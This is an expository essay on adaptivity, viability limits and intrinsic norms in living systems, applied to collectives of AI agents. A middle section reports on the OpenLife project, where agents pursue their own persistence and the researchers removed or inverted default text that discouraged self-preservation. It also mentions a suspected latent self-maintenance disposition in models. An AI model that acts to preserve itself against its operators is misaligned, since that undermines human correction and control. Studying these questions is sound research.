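# Adaptivity and viability limits as a test for norms in AI agent collectives

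## What does it mean for a system to have norms of its own?

In the theory of living systems, adaptivity is a self-maintaining system's capacity to detect that it is drifting toward the limits of its own survival and act to reverse the drift. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced the idea in 2005 while trying to explain how events can be good or bad for a system itself, whatever an observer thinks of them. Philosophers and biologists developed this account with cells and animals in mind. Engineers now run groups of AI programs that keep memories, spend money and talk to one another for weeks at a time, and some of their builders use the same vocabulary. Whether that vocabulary fits these groups depends on what a norm is and where norms come from.

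### Norms and regularities

A norm is a standard by which a state or action counts as good or bad, a success or a failure, whereas a regularity is only a pattern in what happens. A bacterium can fail to move toward sugar, but it makes little sense to describe a planet as failing to follow its orbit, as Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*. If a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers correct the prediction or look for a body they had missed. A bacterium that swims away from its food obeys physics just as strictly as one that swims toward it, so physical law alone cannot be what makes its movement a failure.

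The French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem located the norm in the individual organism, and he denied that departure from the population mean is what makes an organism's condition pathological. He also distinguished between establishing norms and following them, both of which organisms do. It is possible to follow a norm without having established it, as a driver does by keeping to a speed limit set by a legislature.

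David Hume held that no set of statements about what is the case entails a statement about what ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea from Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms among the conditions that make a thing possible. In their example, truthfulness is a norm for anyone who communicates, because linguistic communication could not exist if everybody lied all the time. The same reasoning applied to a bacterium shows that some conditions keep its organisation going and others end it, but not whether the world ought to contain the bacterium.

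Most standards that people apply to machines are derived norms, which come from a designer, operator, user or observer. A coffee machine that delivers cold water is broken because somebody wants coffee, but the same machine may be perfectly adequate as a museum exhibit. An intrinsic norm comes from the system's own organisation and needs, and it would hold even if no one had a use for the system.

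The philosopher Ruth Millikan grounds norms in evolutionary history rather than present organisation. On her account, an organ malfunctions when it stops working in the way for which natural selection favoured it. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse this explanation, arguing that selection favoured the trait because it already did something for the organism. The disagreement matters for AI because training also shapes a system by keeping what works. On a purely historical account, a trained program might therefore have norms because of its past alone, whereas on an organisational account it has them only if something in its present activity depends on them.

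### Systems that produce themselves

In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the most influential description of the kind of organisation that might carry intrinsic norms. A system is autopoietic if its processes keep producing its components and boundary, and the components in turn keep the processes running. A car is not autopoietic, because its parts come from factories and driving it produces no car parts. Nor is a crystal, because its organisation is the arrangement of its molecules and involves no continuing production.

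Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, sketches a minimal chemical case, a protocell (a simple precursor of the living cell) with three reactions:

$$A \to B + W, \qquad B \to C + M, \qquad C + F \to 2A$$

Here F is food that enters from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that assembles into a membrane around the reactions. Together, the three steps turn one A and one F into two A, one W and one M, so the loop makes more of the substance it started from and also its own container. Standards follow from this arrangement, because B has to yield M fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay, or the cell disintegrates. The membrane also has to admit F slowly enough that the cell does not burst and quickly enough that the loop does not run down. Membrane production can therefore be too slow for this cell, whatever the chemist would prefer.

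Maturana and Varela argued that purpose, aim and function belong to an observer's description of a machine, living or otherwise, not to its organisation. Their theory describes what it takes for a cell to remain one cell, but they did not derive norms from this organisation. Later writers who did needed a further premise, and many took it from the philosopher Hans Jonas.

Jonas started from the way organisms persist. A rock persists because forces continue to hold it together, whereas an organism continually exchanges its matter and keeps its form only by eating, breathing and repairing itself. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal" (quoted by Barandiaran and Egbert). Philosophers call such an existence precarious. The organism has to keep acting in order to exist, and it can act badly or too late. Jonas also observed that the more an organism can do, the more it needs.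 An animal, for example, is able to travel to find food but also has to travel to get it.

Precariousness alone is a weak test for norms. A tornado also maintains its own pattern by dissipating energy, but it disappears when temperature and pressure change, and, as Barandiaran remarks, it can do nothing to survive. Di Paolo thought adaptivity had to be added to self-maintenance because of cases that fall between the tornado and the animal.

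### Essential variables

To judge whether an organism is doing well or badly, we need to know which of its properties matter. The standard way to identify them comes from *Design for a Brain* (1952), by the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. Blood pressure is therefore an essential variable, a quantity that must stay within bounds if the system is to persist, and hair length is not. Ashby wanted to settle such cases by starting members of a species from many different states and observing what happens. A large change in an inessential variable causes only a passing disturbance, while a large change in an essential one leads to deviations that grow until the animal has turned into something very different.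 He admitted that the line between the two groups is not sharp, but thought a rough ranking was good enough.

Blood sugar shows how such a variable stays within its bounds. According to Ashby's figures, the concentration of glucose should stay between about 0.06 per cent, below which the tissues starve, and about 0.18 per cent. When it falls to about 0.07 per cent, before it reaches the lower limit, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. Falling blood sugar also makes the person hungry, so they eat.

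A system's viability limit is the edge of the range within which it can maintain its organisation. Ashby's survival criterion uses the same idea: an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside given limits. With several variables, the limits enclose a region of possible states, and the basic norm is to stay inside it. This picture shaped later work on robots and simulated organisms. But an observer can draw limits around any variable in any machine, so limits alone don't show that a norm is the system's own. Ashby described a thermostat whose temperature follows its setting as though the setting were a goal, and anyone can change that setting. He also showed that a car's roof, springs and brakes keep certain variables within narrower bounds, such as the dryness of the passengers' skin and the stress on their bones. The car's norms therefore derive from the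 essential variables of the people who use it.

### Three conditions of agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) combines these ideas into a definition of an agent with three conditions. Individuality requires that the system distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, without an observer drawing the boundary. Interactional asymmetry requires that the system itself, at least sometimes, adjust its interactions with its environment. Normativity requires that it make those adjustments according to norms that its own organisation generates. A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions. A person shaking with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of the movement, but no norm of their own governs the tremor. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own norms, but the mother does the regulating. Adaptivity bears mainly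 on normativity, the condition at issue here.

The definition does not require a system to be alive. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that habits, patterns of brain activity or social processes might form networks that sustain themselves and regulate their surroundings accordingly. But they insist that behaviour alone is weak evidence of norms, and that norms should be attributed to a system based on how it is organised. The definition therefore leaves room in principle for artificial agents, and perhaps for groups with norms distinct from those of their members.

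### Collectives of AI agents

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text. By itself, it is a poor candidate for intrinsic norms. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) examined systems such as ChatGPT against the same conditions and concluded that a language model fails individuality and normativity and partly fails asymmetry, because its own activity did not produce it and it generates no goals of its own. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that some models cannot tell whether an output succeeded without a signal from outside. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, makes evaluation part of the activity, but the designer usually still decides what earns a reward.

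The answer is less clear when many models run together for a long time. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of agents that write to one another in ordinary language and share a lasting environment. Each agent is a language model with a memory that persists between sessions, access to shared tools that the agents can extend, and the ability to act unprompted or ignore a prompt. A collective, as the term is used here, is a group of AI agents that interact over time and share memory, roles or resources. Najarro and colleagues compare the agents to the cells of a body, whose inner complexity is no longer visible when one studies the whole. They also expect collectives to develop "norms", meaning shared conventions, because of what the models absorbed in training. Such a convention may help a group coordinate without being an intrinsic norm of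 the group.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes six agents that the researchers started running on the open internet in spring 2026, with no assigned task beyond their own persistence. The underlying model retains nothing between sessions. A timer starts each agent at intervals and the agent receives text files, largely written by itself, about who it is and how it should act. It can search a store of memories, use online services and exchange messages on the chat platform Discord. Every call to the model costs money from a fixed monthly budget, and the researchers count an exhausted budget as death. People created the accounts and repaired failures. A seventh agent, which does not have its own persistence as a goal, applies changes to code and settings under human oversight.

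An operator rule is an instruction, threshold or program supplied by whoever runs the agents. Some operator rules are in prompts, the standing text that tells a model what role to play. Others are in code, such as OpenLife's budget. The researchers also chose the first wake-up interval and later let the agents change it. Some rules come with the platform. OpenClaw, the open-source software on which OpenLife runs, included default text that cast the agent as an assistant and discouraged self-preservation, and Masumori and colleagues removed or inverted it. An operator's preferences can also enter through training, where they are harder to find because they aren't written in a file. Training also produces habits that nobody intended. Masumori and colleagues suspect that today's models already have a latent disposition toward self-maintenance.

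The researchers write that the budget makes persistence normative for the agents. If they mean an intrinsic norm, the obvious objection is that they chose the budget, decided that running out of it would count as death, and could reverse both decisions with an edit, whereas nobody decided that a cell needs food. Still, an agent that runs out of money does stop, whoever wrote the rule, and a group whose members conserve their funds and keep their shared records in order may look from outside like a system looking after itself. The same conduct could come from a prompt, a line of code or the stories about survival in a model's training data. A collective dissolves when it loses the organisation that makes it one system. What observations would show that a collective of AI agents senses and corrects its own drift toward dissolution, rather than following an operator's rules or habits acquired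 in training?

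## Why does Di Paolo think self-maintenance is not enough?

Di Paolo first argued for adaptivity in reply to a 2002 article by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela. In it, they abandoned Varela's earlier view that purpose belongs only to an observer's description, and treated purpose as intrinsic to life. Di Paolo wanted to keep this conclusion, but he thought that self-production alone could not support it.

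An autopoietic system produces itself, which makes it an individual with something to lose. Weber and Varela infer that events have a value from its point of view, depending on whether they help or threaten its continuation. Enactive theorists, who explain mind through the activity of living bodies, call this evaluation of the world sense-making. The usual example is a bacterium that swims toward sugar, which is food for the bacterium because it metabolises it.

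### Conservation has no degrees

Di Paolo argues that sense-making does not follow from self-production, because self-production guarantees only conservation. A sealed jar conserves the number of marbles inside it without doing anything to regulate that number. Homeostasis requires something in the system to act to keep a variable within bounds, as the adrenal glands do when blood sugar falls. Maturana and Varela called autopoietic systems homeostatic, and wrote in a passage quoted by García-Valdecasas (2021) in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that these systems "subordinate all the changes to the maintenance of their own organisation". But their definition requires only that production continue, and includes no mechanism for detecting or responding to threats to it.

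Conservation also has no degrees. A system either has an autopoietic organisation or lacks one, so a cell with an hour's supply of food has it just as fully as a cell with a week's supply. By this standard, nothing is wrong for someone falling off a cliff until they land, because their organisation stays intact during the fall. Once it fails, there is no longer a living system whose behaviour the standard could guide. Illness, fatigue and stress also make no difference by this standard, since a feverish animal produces itself just as a healthy one does.

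Suppose a bacterium is in a drop of water with more sugar on one side, and even the poorer side has enough to keep it alive for now. Its organisation is intact on both sides, so self-production gives no reason to count the richer side as better, or swimming toward it as correct. If the sugar on the poorer side starts to run out, the cell violates no norm of self-production until it dies. An adaptive bacterium responds to where its condition is heading. Di Paolo argues that for this cell, sugar is nutritious, but the direction in which its concentration rises is also useful, and swimming that way is sometimes the right thing to do.

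Weber and Varela could answer that a living system constantly meets and overcomes small breakdowns, such as a shortage of sugar. But by an all-or-nothing standard, a shortage that leaves the organisation intact is not a breakdown. Calling it one presupposes a scale on which the cell is worse off than before, and Di Paolo thinks such a scale is missing.

### The definition of adaptivity

Di Paolo defines adaptivity as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to the environment. When those states come sufficiently close to the viability limit, the regulation must have two results:

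1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead toward the limit from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts on them differently.
2. As a consequence, it brings dangerous tendencies closer to safe ones or turns them into safe ones, so that no future state reaches the limit while still heading outward.

The phrase "in some circumstances" means that a system can be adaptive toward some dangers but not others. For example, rising carbon dioxide in the blood makes a person breathe harder, but carbon monoxide triggers no comparable response and can kill someone in their sleep. The regulation may work inwardly, as when a cold animal burns more fuel, or outwardly, as when it moves into the sun.

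The definition does not require a system to act while it is well inside its range. Near the limit, the system must respond to tendencies, which are directions of change. Two animals may have the same low body temperature while one is cooling and the other is warming up, and only the first is in growing danger. The system must also treat the two cases differently. An animal that shivered constantly would survive many cold nights, but the shivering would kill it in a heatwave.

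The words "as a consequence" rule out recovery by luck. If a current carries a starving bacterium into a patch of sugar, the cell recovers, but not because it distinguished anything. The requirement about heading outward applies only at the moment the system reaches the limit. The system may slow its decline before reversing it, and may even touch the limit if it is no longer moving outward by then.

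Monitoring and regulation are therefore both necessary. The person falling from the cliff may know exactly what is about to happen but has no means of stopping the fall. An early heart pacemaker had the opposite defect. It kept its owner alive but delivered pulses at the same rate whether they were asleep or running.

An adaptive act also unfolds in phases, which mere conservation does not. Di Paolo drew on the philosopher Susanne Langer, who described the acts of living things as having four phases: a beginning, an acceleration, a turning point (the "consummation") and a closing cadence. When a walker loses water on a hot day, for example, the blood becomes saltier. Thirst grows and the kidneys retain more water until the walker finds a stream and drinks, after which the thirst subsides and the kidneys return to normal. This response started because of a danger and ended because the danger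 had passed, which a record of the tendencies would show but a record of survival would not, since the walker's organisation stays intact throughout.

Adaptivity comes in degrees. One system may detect more kinds of danger than another, detect them earlier, or have more ways of responding. Adaptivity can also be recursive, meaning that a system can regulate its own ways of regulating. A climber who arrives at high altitude, for example, breathes harder at once. Over the following weeks the body makes more red blood cells, and breathing the same thin air takes less effort. These differences in adaptivity let Di Paolo describe health in a way that self-production does not. An ill organism may still be alive and adaptive but have fewer ways to cope with whatever happens next.

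### Robust cells and adaptive cells

Robustness is the ability to survive disturbances, whether or not anything detects or counteracts them. Adaptivity is only one way to achieve it. The dormant spores of some bacteria survive boiling water that would kill the same species in its active form, mainly because of how the spore is built. An adaptive organism can therefore be more fragile than one that does almost nothing, and we cannot tell from survival figures alone whether an organism is adaptive. Di Paolo also warned against inferring adaptivity directly from behaviour.

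The first computer model of autopoiesis, which Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published in 1974, is robust in this limited sense. Particles move about on a grid, and a catalyst turns some of them into links that join into a closed chain around it. Links sometimes decay and leave a gap in the chain. A spare link usually drifts into the gap and closes it before the catalyst escapes. But the catalyst makes links in the same way whether the chain is whole or broken, and nothing else in the model responds to a gap, so the repair depends on spare links that happen to be there.

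Di Paolo contrasts such models with the chemoton, a theoretical minimal cell designed by the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti. It couples a metabolic cycle, a template molecule that copies itself, and a membrane. Copying the template releases a by-product that the membrane needs to grow, so the membrane grows in step with its contents. If products accumulate, they slow the reactions that make them. A disturbance in one part thus changes the rates of the others in ways that tend to offset it, so Di Paolo counts the chemoton as adaptive. This classification is debatable because the chemoton has no obvious part dedicated to detecting trouble, and critics can question whether reactions that merely slow one another down distinguish anything. The answer depends on how much machinery regulation requires, which theorists of biological organisation disagree about.

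### What self-production still provides

Di Paolo grants that, even without adaptivity, self-production sets one norm, to continue existing, which a system either meets or fails to meet. But he argues that self-production doesn't give the system access to this norm. In a 2009 article that García-Valdecasas quotes, Di Paolo writes that a system needs "access to how it currently stands against the all-or-nothing barrier". Adaptivity provides this access and, with it, graded norms, by which some of the states that a system can survive are better than others.

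A system could therefore have a viability limit of its own without having access to it. The protocell with three reactions has a rate of membrane production below which it falls apart, whether or not any part of the cell responds when the rate drops. Evidence that a system has intrinsic limits does not show that it regulates itself in relation to them.

### Do graded norms depend on regulation?

Some theorists think circular self-maintenance is enough for purpose. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, argued that an organism has an intrinsic purpose because the effects of its activity help determine the conditions of its own existence. This circularity lies in the organism's constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme channels a chemical reaction or a pipe channels water. These constraints depend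 on one another for their production and repair. Mossio and Bich call this arrangement closure and hold that it needs no further mechanism to count as purposive.

One of them has since changed his position. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) argues that closure alone gives a yes-or-no result: either the organism is alive and has achieved its purpose, or it is not. Something could count as a threat to such a system only after the system had failed, because the system could do nothing about the threat beyond replacing parts. The argument is close to Di Paolo's, but Bich adds evidence from ordinary cells. A cell makes the energy-carrying molecule ATP only when its supply is low, divides only at certain moments, and never synthesises all its possible proteins at once. To do this, it needs components such as kinases (enzymes that switch other enzymes on or off), which respond to conditions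 inside or outside the cell by changing what other components do. Bich concludes that closure explains how a living system has a goal, while regulation explains how it pursues one. Without regulation, the system could neither make a mistake nor correct one.

Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio assign the two jobs to two orders of norms. The basic processes of self-maintenance set first-order norms, which a part either satisfies or does not. Regulation sets second-order norms, and a part malfunctions when it satisfies the first-order norms but not the second-order ones. In their example, an animal senses danger, its nervous system shifts the body from rest to exertion, and the heart pumps harder. A coronary artery that cannot widen enough to carry the extra blood malfunctions, even if it worked well at rest.

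Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, replies that this definition leaves out obvious failures. An artery that slowly narrows while the body is at rest does harm, but it would not count as malfunctioning because it has received no command to change. A nervous system that failed to issue a needed command would not count either, because the definition applies only to the part that receives the command. Barandiaran traces both problems to the assumption that the norms of basic self-maintenance must be all or nothing, which means that any question of better or worse has to be settled at a higher order. He also denies that regulation consists of switches between one way of living and another, because hormone levels rise and fall gradually and a heart is rarely fully at rest or fully under stress.

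Barandiaran argues instead that graded norms come from viability itself. To recover, a starving organism needs food at a certain minimum rate, which is higher the closer it is to death. He calls the whole pattern of such requirements the normative field. The same requirements apply to regulators and basic processes, so a regulator can malfunction just as an artery can. He also doubts that biologists could cleanly separate regulators from basic processes. A typical complex cell can make about 30,000 different proteins but has only hundreds of metabolites, and much of its regulation acts on other regulation. It has no stable underlying layer of basic self-maintenance that would continue by itself.

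An opponent might say that this account overlooks damage whenever another part makes up for it. If one kidney fails and the other takes over its work, the blood is still clean and the requirement is met. Barandiaran answers that the compensation does its own damage, because the remaining kidney filters more blood than it can sustain and its tissue scars over the years. A system can therefore stay within its limits today by wearing down its capacity to stay there, and an observer who checks only current performance will miss this.

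Barandiaran and Di Paolo agree that a line between life and death is not enough to explain norms, which also come in degrees, but they disagree about where the degrees come from. Di Paolo thinks they arise with a system's ability to detect and reverse its own tendencies. On Barandiaran's view, a starving cell needs food more urgently than a well-fed one whether or not any part of it registers the difference, and adaptivity enables the cell to follow a graded norm that already applies to it. This view seems to better explain cases like carbon monoxide, which is bad for a sleeper who cannot detect it. Adaptivity is still just as important as a test, because on either view a system that cannot detect its own decline is not guided by its norms.

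Adding regulation may also create a philosophical problem. Cuciniello (2025), in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, credited the organisational approach with bringing biological purpose within natural science. A later paper by Cuciniello gives a more mixed assessment of two versions of the approach. The minimal version, about maintaining a stable organisation, succeeds but reduces purpose to physiological self-maintenance. The version that adds regulation can deal with change and development, but struggles to remain naturalistic. Di Paolo's definition is less open to this objection than it might be, because it refers only to states, tendencies and a limit, and does not attribute a goal to the system in advance.

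### Who benefits?

García-Valdecasas believes that all these accounts omit the most important thing, a beneficiary. He argues that a process has a purpose only if it takes place for the good of someone or something, and self-organisation never identifies who or what that is. In his example, a set of molecules contains A, which helps to produce B, B helps to produce C, and C helps to produce more A. The set has the defining features of autopoiesis except a membrane, but nothing benefits from its activity. The existing molecules of A do not benefit, because the new ones are different molecules, and the set cannot benefit, because it is only an abstraction. The reactions also use up the materials they depend on. The fact that one thing is necessary for another does not make the second the purpose of the first, since hearts are also necessary for heart attacks.

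The example works against anyone who derives purpose from self-production alone, but Di Paolo had already given up that position. The molecules do not distinguish a falling supply of materials from a rising one, and they do nothing to reverse the fall. The remaining question is whose good an adaptive system serves when it regulates itself. Bich does not discuss García-Valdecasas, but a distinction he takes from Jonas suggests an answer. A feedback mechanism in isolation serves a purpose without having one, because something else has to build and maintain it. In an organism, the regulator helps preserve the organisation that produces it. The beneficiary is then this organised whole, and there is no need to look for a further self behind it.

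The heart attacks are easier to deal with, because other organs depend on the heart's pumping but not on its attacks. Barandiaran uses the same reasoning to argue that chance benefits are not functions. He imagines a farmer who unconsciously gives more food to brown-eyed rabbits because their eyes remind her of an old girlfriend. Brown eyes help these rabbits survive, but feeding the rabbit is not their function, because a trait has a function only if the rest of the organism relies on what it contributes.

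García-Valdecasas would probably still ask what makes the whole an individual and not just a collection of constraints. He favours a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, in which two self-organising processes keep each other from running to exhaustion. In Deacon's hypothetical example, the autogen, a set of catalysts produces molecules that form a shell around it. The shell halts the reactions, but if it breaks where raw materials are available, they start again and build a new one. This is an ingenious account of how an individual might persist, but by Di Paolo's definition the autogen looks robust and not adaptive, because it rebuilds after a rupture instead of detecting a tendency towards one and reversing it in time. The objection still shows that we have to say what a system is before we can say that an act of regulation benefits it. This is a serious difficulty with a group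 of agents, because the same regulation might preserve the group, its individual members or the operator's business.

### Norms that only forbid

The philosopher Barrett raises a different problem in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*. Survival norms rule out the states a system must avoid, but they don't rank the many states in which it would survive. He argues that adaptivity doesn't change this because an adaptive system aims only to restore its viability, not to improve. If restoring viability happens to improve the system, he calls the result "just proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change". He doubts that a theory based only on survival norms could account for creativity and enjoyment, or explain growth and innovation as anything but accidents.

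Part of this objection depends on a large neutral zone in which nothing matters. Barandiaran suggests that some organisms may have no such zone. A cell that can die from taking in too much as well as too little may have to alternate between the two dangers all its life, so that every state it occupies calls for some action. Near a limit, a norm against crossing it also determines what the organism has to do. A starving bacterium, for example, has to move toward sugar. Neither point explains why a safe and well-fed animal should play. Barandiaran allows that one could measure degrees of functioning by distance from an optimum instead of distance from death, but avoiding death does not by itself determine what the optimum is. Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, considers the organism's situated interactions as well as its survival, and these interactions may have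 norms of their own.

Barrett's objection therefore counts against adaptivity as a complete theory of value, and Di Paolo does not answer it in his 2005 argument. The objection is weaker against adaptivity as a test of whether a system corrects its own drift toward dissolution, because that test requires only a norm against dissolving. A collective that passed would have shown that it can detect and reverse its own decline, but it might still have no standard of its own for choosing between two projects when it could survive either.

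## How can distance from the viability limit be measured?

Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires a system to respond when it is "sufficiently close" to its viability limit, and to distinguish tendencies toward the limit from tendencies away from it. But it doesn't specify how close that is or how to measure a tendency. Barandiaran and Egbert thought these gaps made it impossible to quantify adaptive behaviour. They also asked whether a system might cross some limits and return. They addressed these problems with a simulated cell simple enough to solve largely on paper.

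### A cell with one variable

The model reduces a cell's whole metabolism to one concentration, A, and everything it needs from outside to another, F, for food. Two units of A and one of F react to form three units of A, so A helps to make more of itself. The reaction can also run backwards, and A decays into waste that has no further effect. The concentration of A therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\frac{k_b A^3}{6} + \frac{k_f F A^2}{2} - k_d A$$

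The first term is the backward reaction, the second is the forward reaction, and the third is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set the constants at $k_b = 0.45$, $k_f = 1$ and $k_d = 1$, which gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\,(-0.075A^2 + 0.5FA - 1)$$

A stays constant where this expression equals zero. That happens when A is zero, and also when the bracket is zero, which by the quadratic formula means

$$A = \frac{0.5F \pm \sqrt{0.25F^2 - 0.3}}{0.15}$$

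With F at 1.4, the square root is about 0.436 and the two solutions are 7.57 and 1.76. The concentration falls at a rate of about 0.4 when A = 1, rises at about 1.3 when A = 3, and falls at about 7 when A = 9. A cell that starts above 1.76 therefore settles at 7.57, while the concentration in one that starts below 1.76 falls toward zero. Zero and 7.57 are stable states, and 1.76 is the unstable point between them.

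When the food level F is below about 1.095, where $0.25F^2 = 0.3$, the number under the square root is negative and the only steady state left is zero. Barandiaran and Egbert give this threshold as 1.09. Below it, A cannot replace itself as fast as it disappears, however much of it the cell has. At F = 1, for example, even at the most favourable concentration of A, about 3.3, the cell loses A at a rate of about 17 per cent per unit of time.

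Nobody entered the numbers 1.76 and 1.09 into the model as limits. They follow from the rates at which the cell makes and loses A, and they move when those rates change. In general, the critical food level is

$$F_c = \frac{2}{k_f}\sqrt{\frac{2k_b k_d}{3}}$$

If A decayed twice as fast, the critical level would rise to about 1.55, and a cell living safely at F = 1.4 would start to die without the modeller redrawing any boundary. Barandiaran and Egbert chose this reaction because it produces two stable states, so they ensured that a limit would exist, but the chemistry determines its position.

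### Regions between safety and death

In the model, a tendency is the direction and speed at which A is changing, given the present food. "Close to the limit" can also be defined exactly, because the model allows for states in which the cell is declining but can still recover. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the living states into the following regions.

| Region | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Viable | The cell survives if its conditions stay as they are. |
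| Precarious | The cell dies if its conditions stay as they are, but a change could save it. |
| Terminal | The cell is still alive but dies whatever happens to its conditions. |
| Adaptive | This part of the precarious region contains the states from which the cell's own behaviour can bring it to safety. |
| Futile | This part of the precarious region contains the states from which the cell's own behaviour cannot save it. |

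The model thus replaces a single line between life and death with two edges. Crossing from the viable to the precarious region is a failure that the cell can reverse until it reaches the terminal region. The edges of the adaptive and futile regions also depend on where the food is and how well the cell can reach it. Two cells with the same metabolism have the same viable region, but the faster swimmer may have a larger adaptive region.

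The equation alone does not define a terminal region, because some food level would always let a cell recover as long as any A remains. For a cell with a low concentration of A to start growing again, the food level F must exceed $2/A + 0.15A$. When A is 0.5, that threshold is about 4.1, far above any food level in the simulations. Recovery is impossible only if something limits how much or how fast F can increase. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest the permeability of the membrane, which limits how much food can enter at a time. The point of no return therefore depends on this further limit, and anyone who estimates that point has to justify the limit they choose.

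### The normative field

Suppose two cells are both declining at F = 1. The first has A at 5 and will recover if the food level rises slightly above the critical value within a short time. The second has A at 2 and needs a food level of 1.3 to recover. If nothing changes for one unit of time, its A drops to about 1.4 and it needs about 1.65. The gap between present and required food is therefore an incomplete measure of danger, because it grows as the cell declines.

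The normative field takes this into account. For each precarious state, it gives the smallest change in conditions that would return the system to the viable region. In this model, that is the lowest constant rate of increase in F that would get the cell there before it enters the terminal region. The required rate is small for a cell that has little food but plenty of A, because it has time to recover, and large for a cell that is short of both. Inside the viable region, the rate is zero.

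Barandiaran has since explained why the field should specify a rate rather than a total. Someone who has missed several meals does not have to eat everything they need at once. If the norm concerned only the total, they would have done nothing wrong until the last moment when eating could still save them. A required rate lets us judge their behaviour before then. Barandiaran also changed the goal from reaching the viable region to avoiding irreversible disintegration, to allow for cells that have no viable region.

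Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual" because they depend on what would happen under conditions that may never arise. The field is therefore not a mechanism in the cell, and norms are harder to observe than a temperature or a concentration. A record of one cell's life shows what the cell did and whether it survived, but not the smallest change that would have saved it. To find that change, an observer needs a reliable model or many similar cells whose conditions can be varied.

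### Three swimmers

Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following as behaviour whose effect correlates positively with the normative field. In the model, a precarious cell follows the norm when its movement increases its food and goes against the norm when its behaviour reduces its food. Behaviour with no effect on food has zero correlation, but it is hardly neutral, because a precarious cell will die unless something changes.

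The definition was tested on simulated cells in a flat space where food is most concentrated at one point. The cells swim roughly as the bacterium *E. coli* does. Each compares the present food level with the level 0.01 time units earlier, with a small random error. If food seems to be increasing, the cell continues in a straight line. Otherwise, it usually tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Three cells started at different distances from the peak, and each was simulated for five time units.

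One cell began in the precarious region, moved toward the food, turned away for a while, and then reached the viable region. It left that region once more before returning for good. It would have died without any change in its food, so its behaviour saved it despite these two mistakes. Another cell also stayed alive in the viable region. The remaining cell first drifted slightly away from the food, and its A had fallen to about 2 by the time it turned around. It then moved toward the food, but too slowly, and it entered the terminal region and died.

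Survival is therefore a poor guide to whether a cell follows its norms. The dying cell was following the norm at the end, and the one that recovered had twice gone against it. An observer can use the field to assess each stretch of behaviour separately, by comparing its direction and size with what the situation required. Barandiaran later named three ways of falling short. A trait is subfunctional if it works in the right direction but too weakly, malfunctional if it works in the wrong direction or at random, and nonfunctional if it does nothing when it is needed. For example, an animal that is getting too cold might shiver too little, sweat, or not respond at all.

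A simpler version of the model shows how behaviour enlarges the range of states from which a cell can recover. The random swimming gives way to a perfect climber that always heads straight for the peak. At a distance x from the peak, the food level is $2e^{-x^2}$ and the cell approaches at a speed of 0.1x, so its food increases at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = 0.2\,F\,\ln\frac{2}{F}$$

Suppose the climber starts at F = 1 with A at 5. It would die if it stayed there, but by climbing it reaches the critical food level after about 0.7 time units, when A is still above 4, and recovers. This starting point is in the adaptive region. A climber that starts at F = 0.5 needs about 4.2 time units to reach the same food level. By then it has too little A left to recover, no matter how much it had at first, so it is in the futile region and dies even though it follows the norm perfectly.

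Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge a weakness in this definition. More food is always better for this cell, so it can follow the norm by moving toward food without being sensitive to its own A. A positive correlation shows that the cell's behaviour has the effect the norm requires, but not that the cell detected its own decline, which adaptivity requires.

### Fixed bounds and viability kernels

Ashby's limits were fixed bounds on essential variables. In the newer model, no single value of A marks the edge of safety. A cell with A at 1.5 will die if food stays at 1.4 but live if food stays at 2. The limit depends on both the cell and its surroundings. An observer who relied on a fixed alarm level for A would sometimes raise the alarm for a safe cell and sometimes miss one in danger.

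The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed Ashby's idea into a general theory of systems that have to stay within constraints. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its constraints forever. Suppose we count the model cell as dead when A falls below some small value, and the only available action is the perfect climber's movement. The kernel then consists of the viable and adaptive regions together. If we allow outside help, the kernel also includes the futile states from which that help could still save the cell.

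The kernel shows only whether survival is still possible, not whether the system will take the action that saves it or how urgent that action is. The normative field adds a direction and a minimum effort. The two are best used together, since it makes little sense to criticise a system for failing to recover from a state outside its kernel.

A cell with more than one essential variable may die while moving toward a safe state. McShaffrey and Beer (2026), in *Viability Space Decomposition*, give a method for finding such cases. They define death as reaching the limit while the system's state is still moving outward, which makes precise a similar phrase in Di Paolo's definition.

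One of their examples is a cell with two kinds of molecule, each of which speeds up production of the other. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1 or if their sum exceeds 20, which makes it burst. It has a healthy stable state at concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, but some cells heading for that state burst on the way because their combined concentration passes 20. In the model with only A, knowing which stable state the cell was approaching was enough to predict its fate at a constant food level, but here we also have to know the path it takes.

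McShaffrey and Beer separate safe paths from fatal ones by finding the point where a path just touches the limit and then continues to the healthy state. They trace this path backwards in time to get a curve, which they call a mortality manifold, that divides cells that will survive from cells that will burst. Simulating many starting states and recording which ones die is an alternative, but it can miss narrow regions of danger. When they added movement between two food sources, simulating a million starting states at each of nine positions missed two thin fatal regions that the calculation found.

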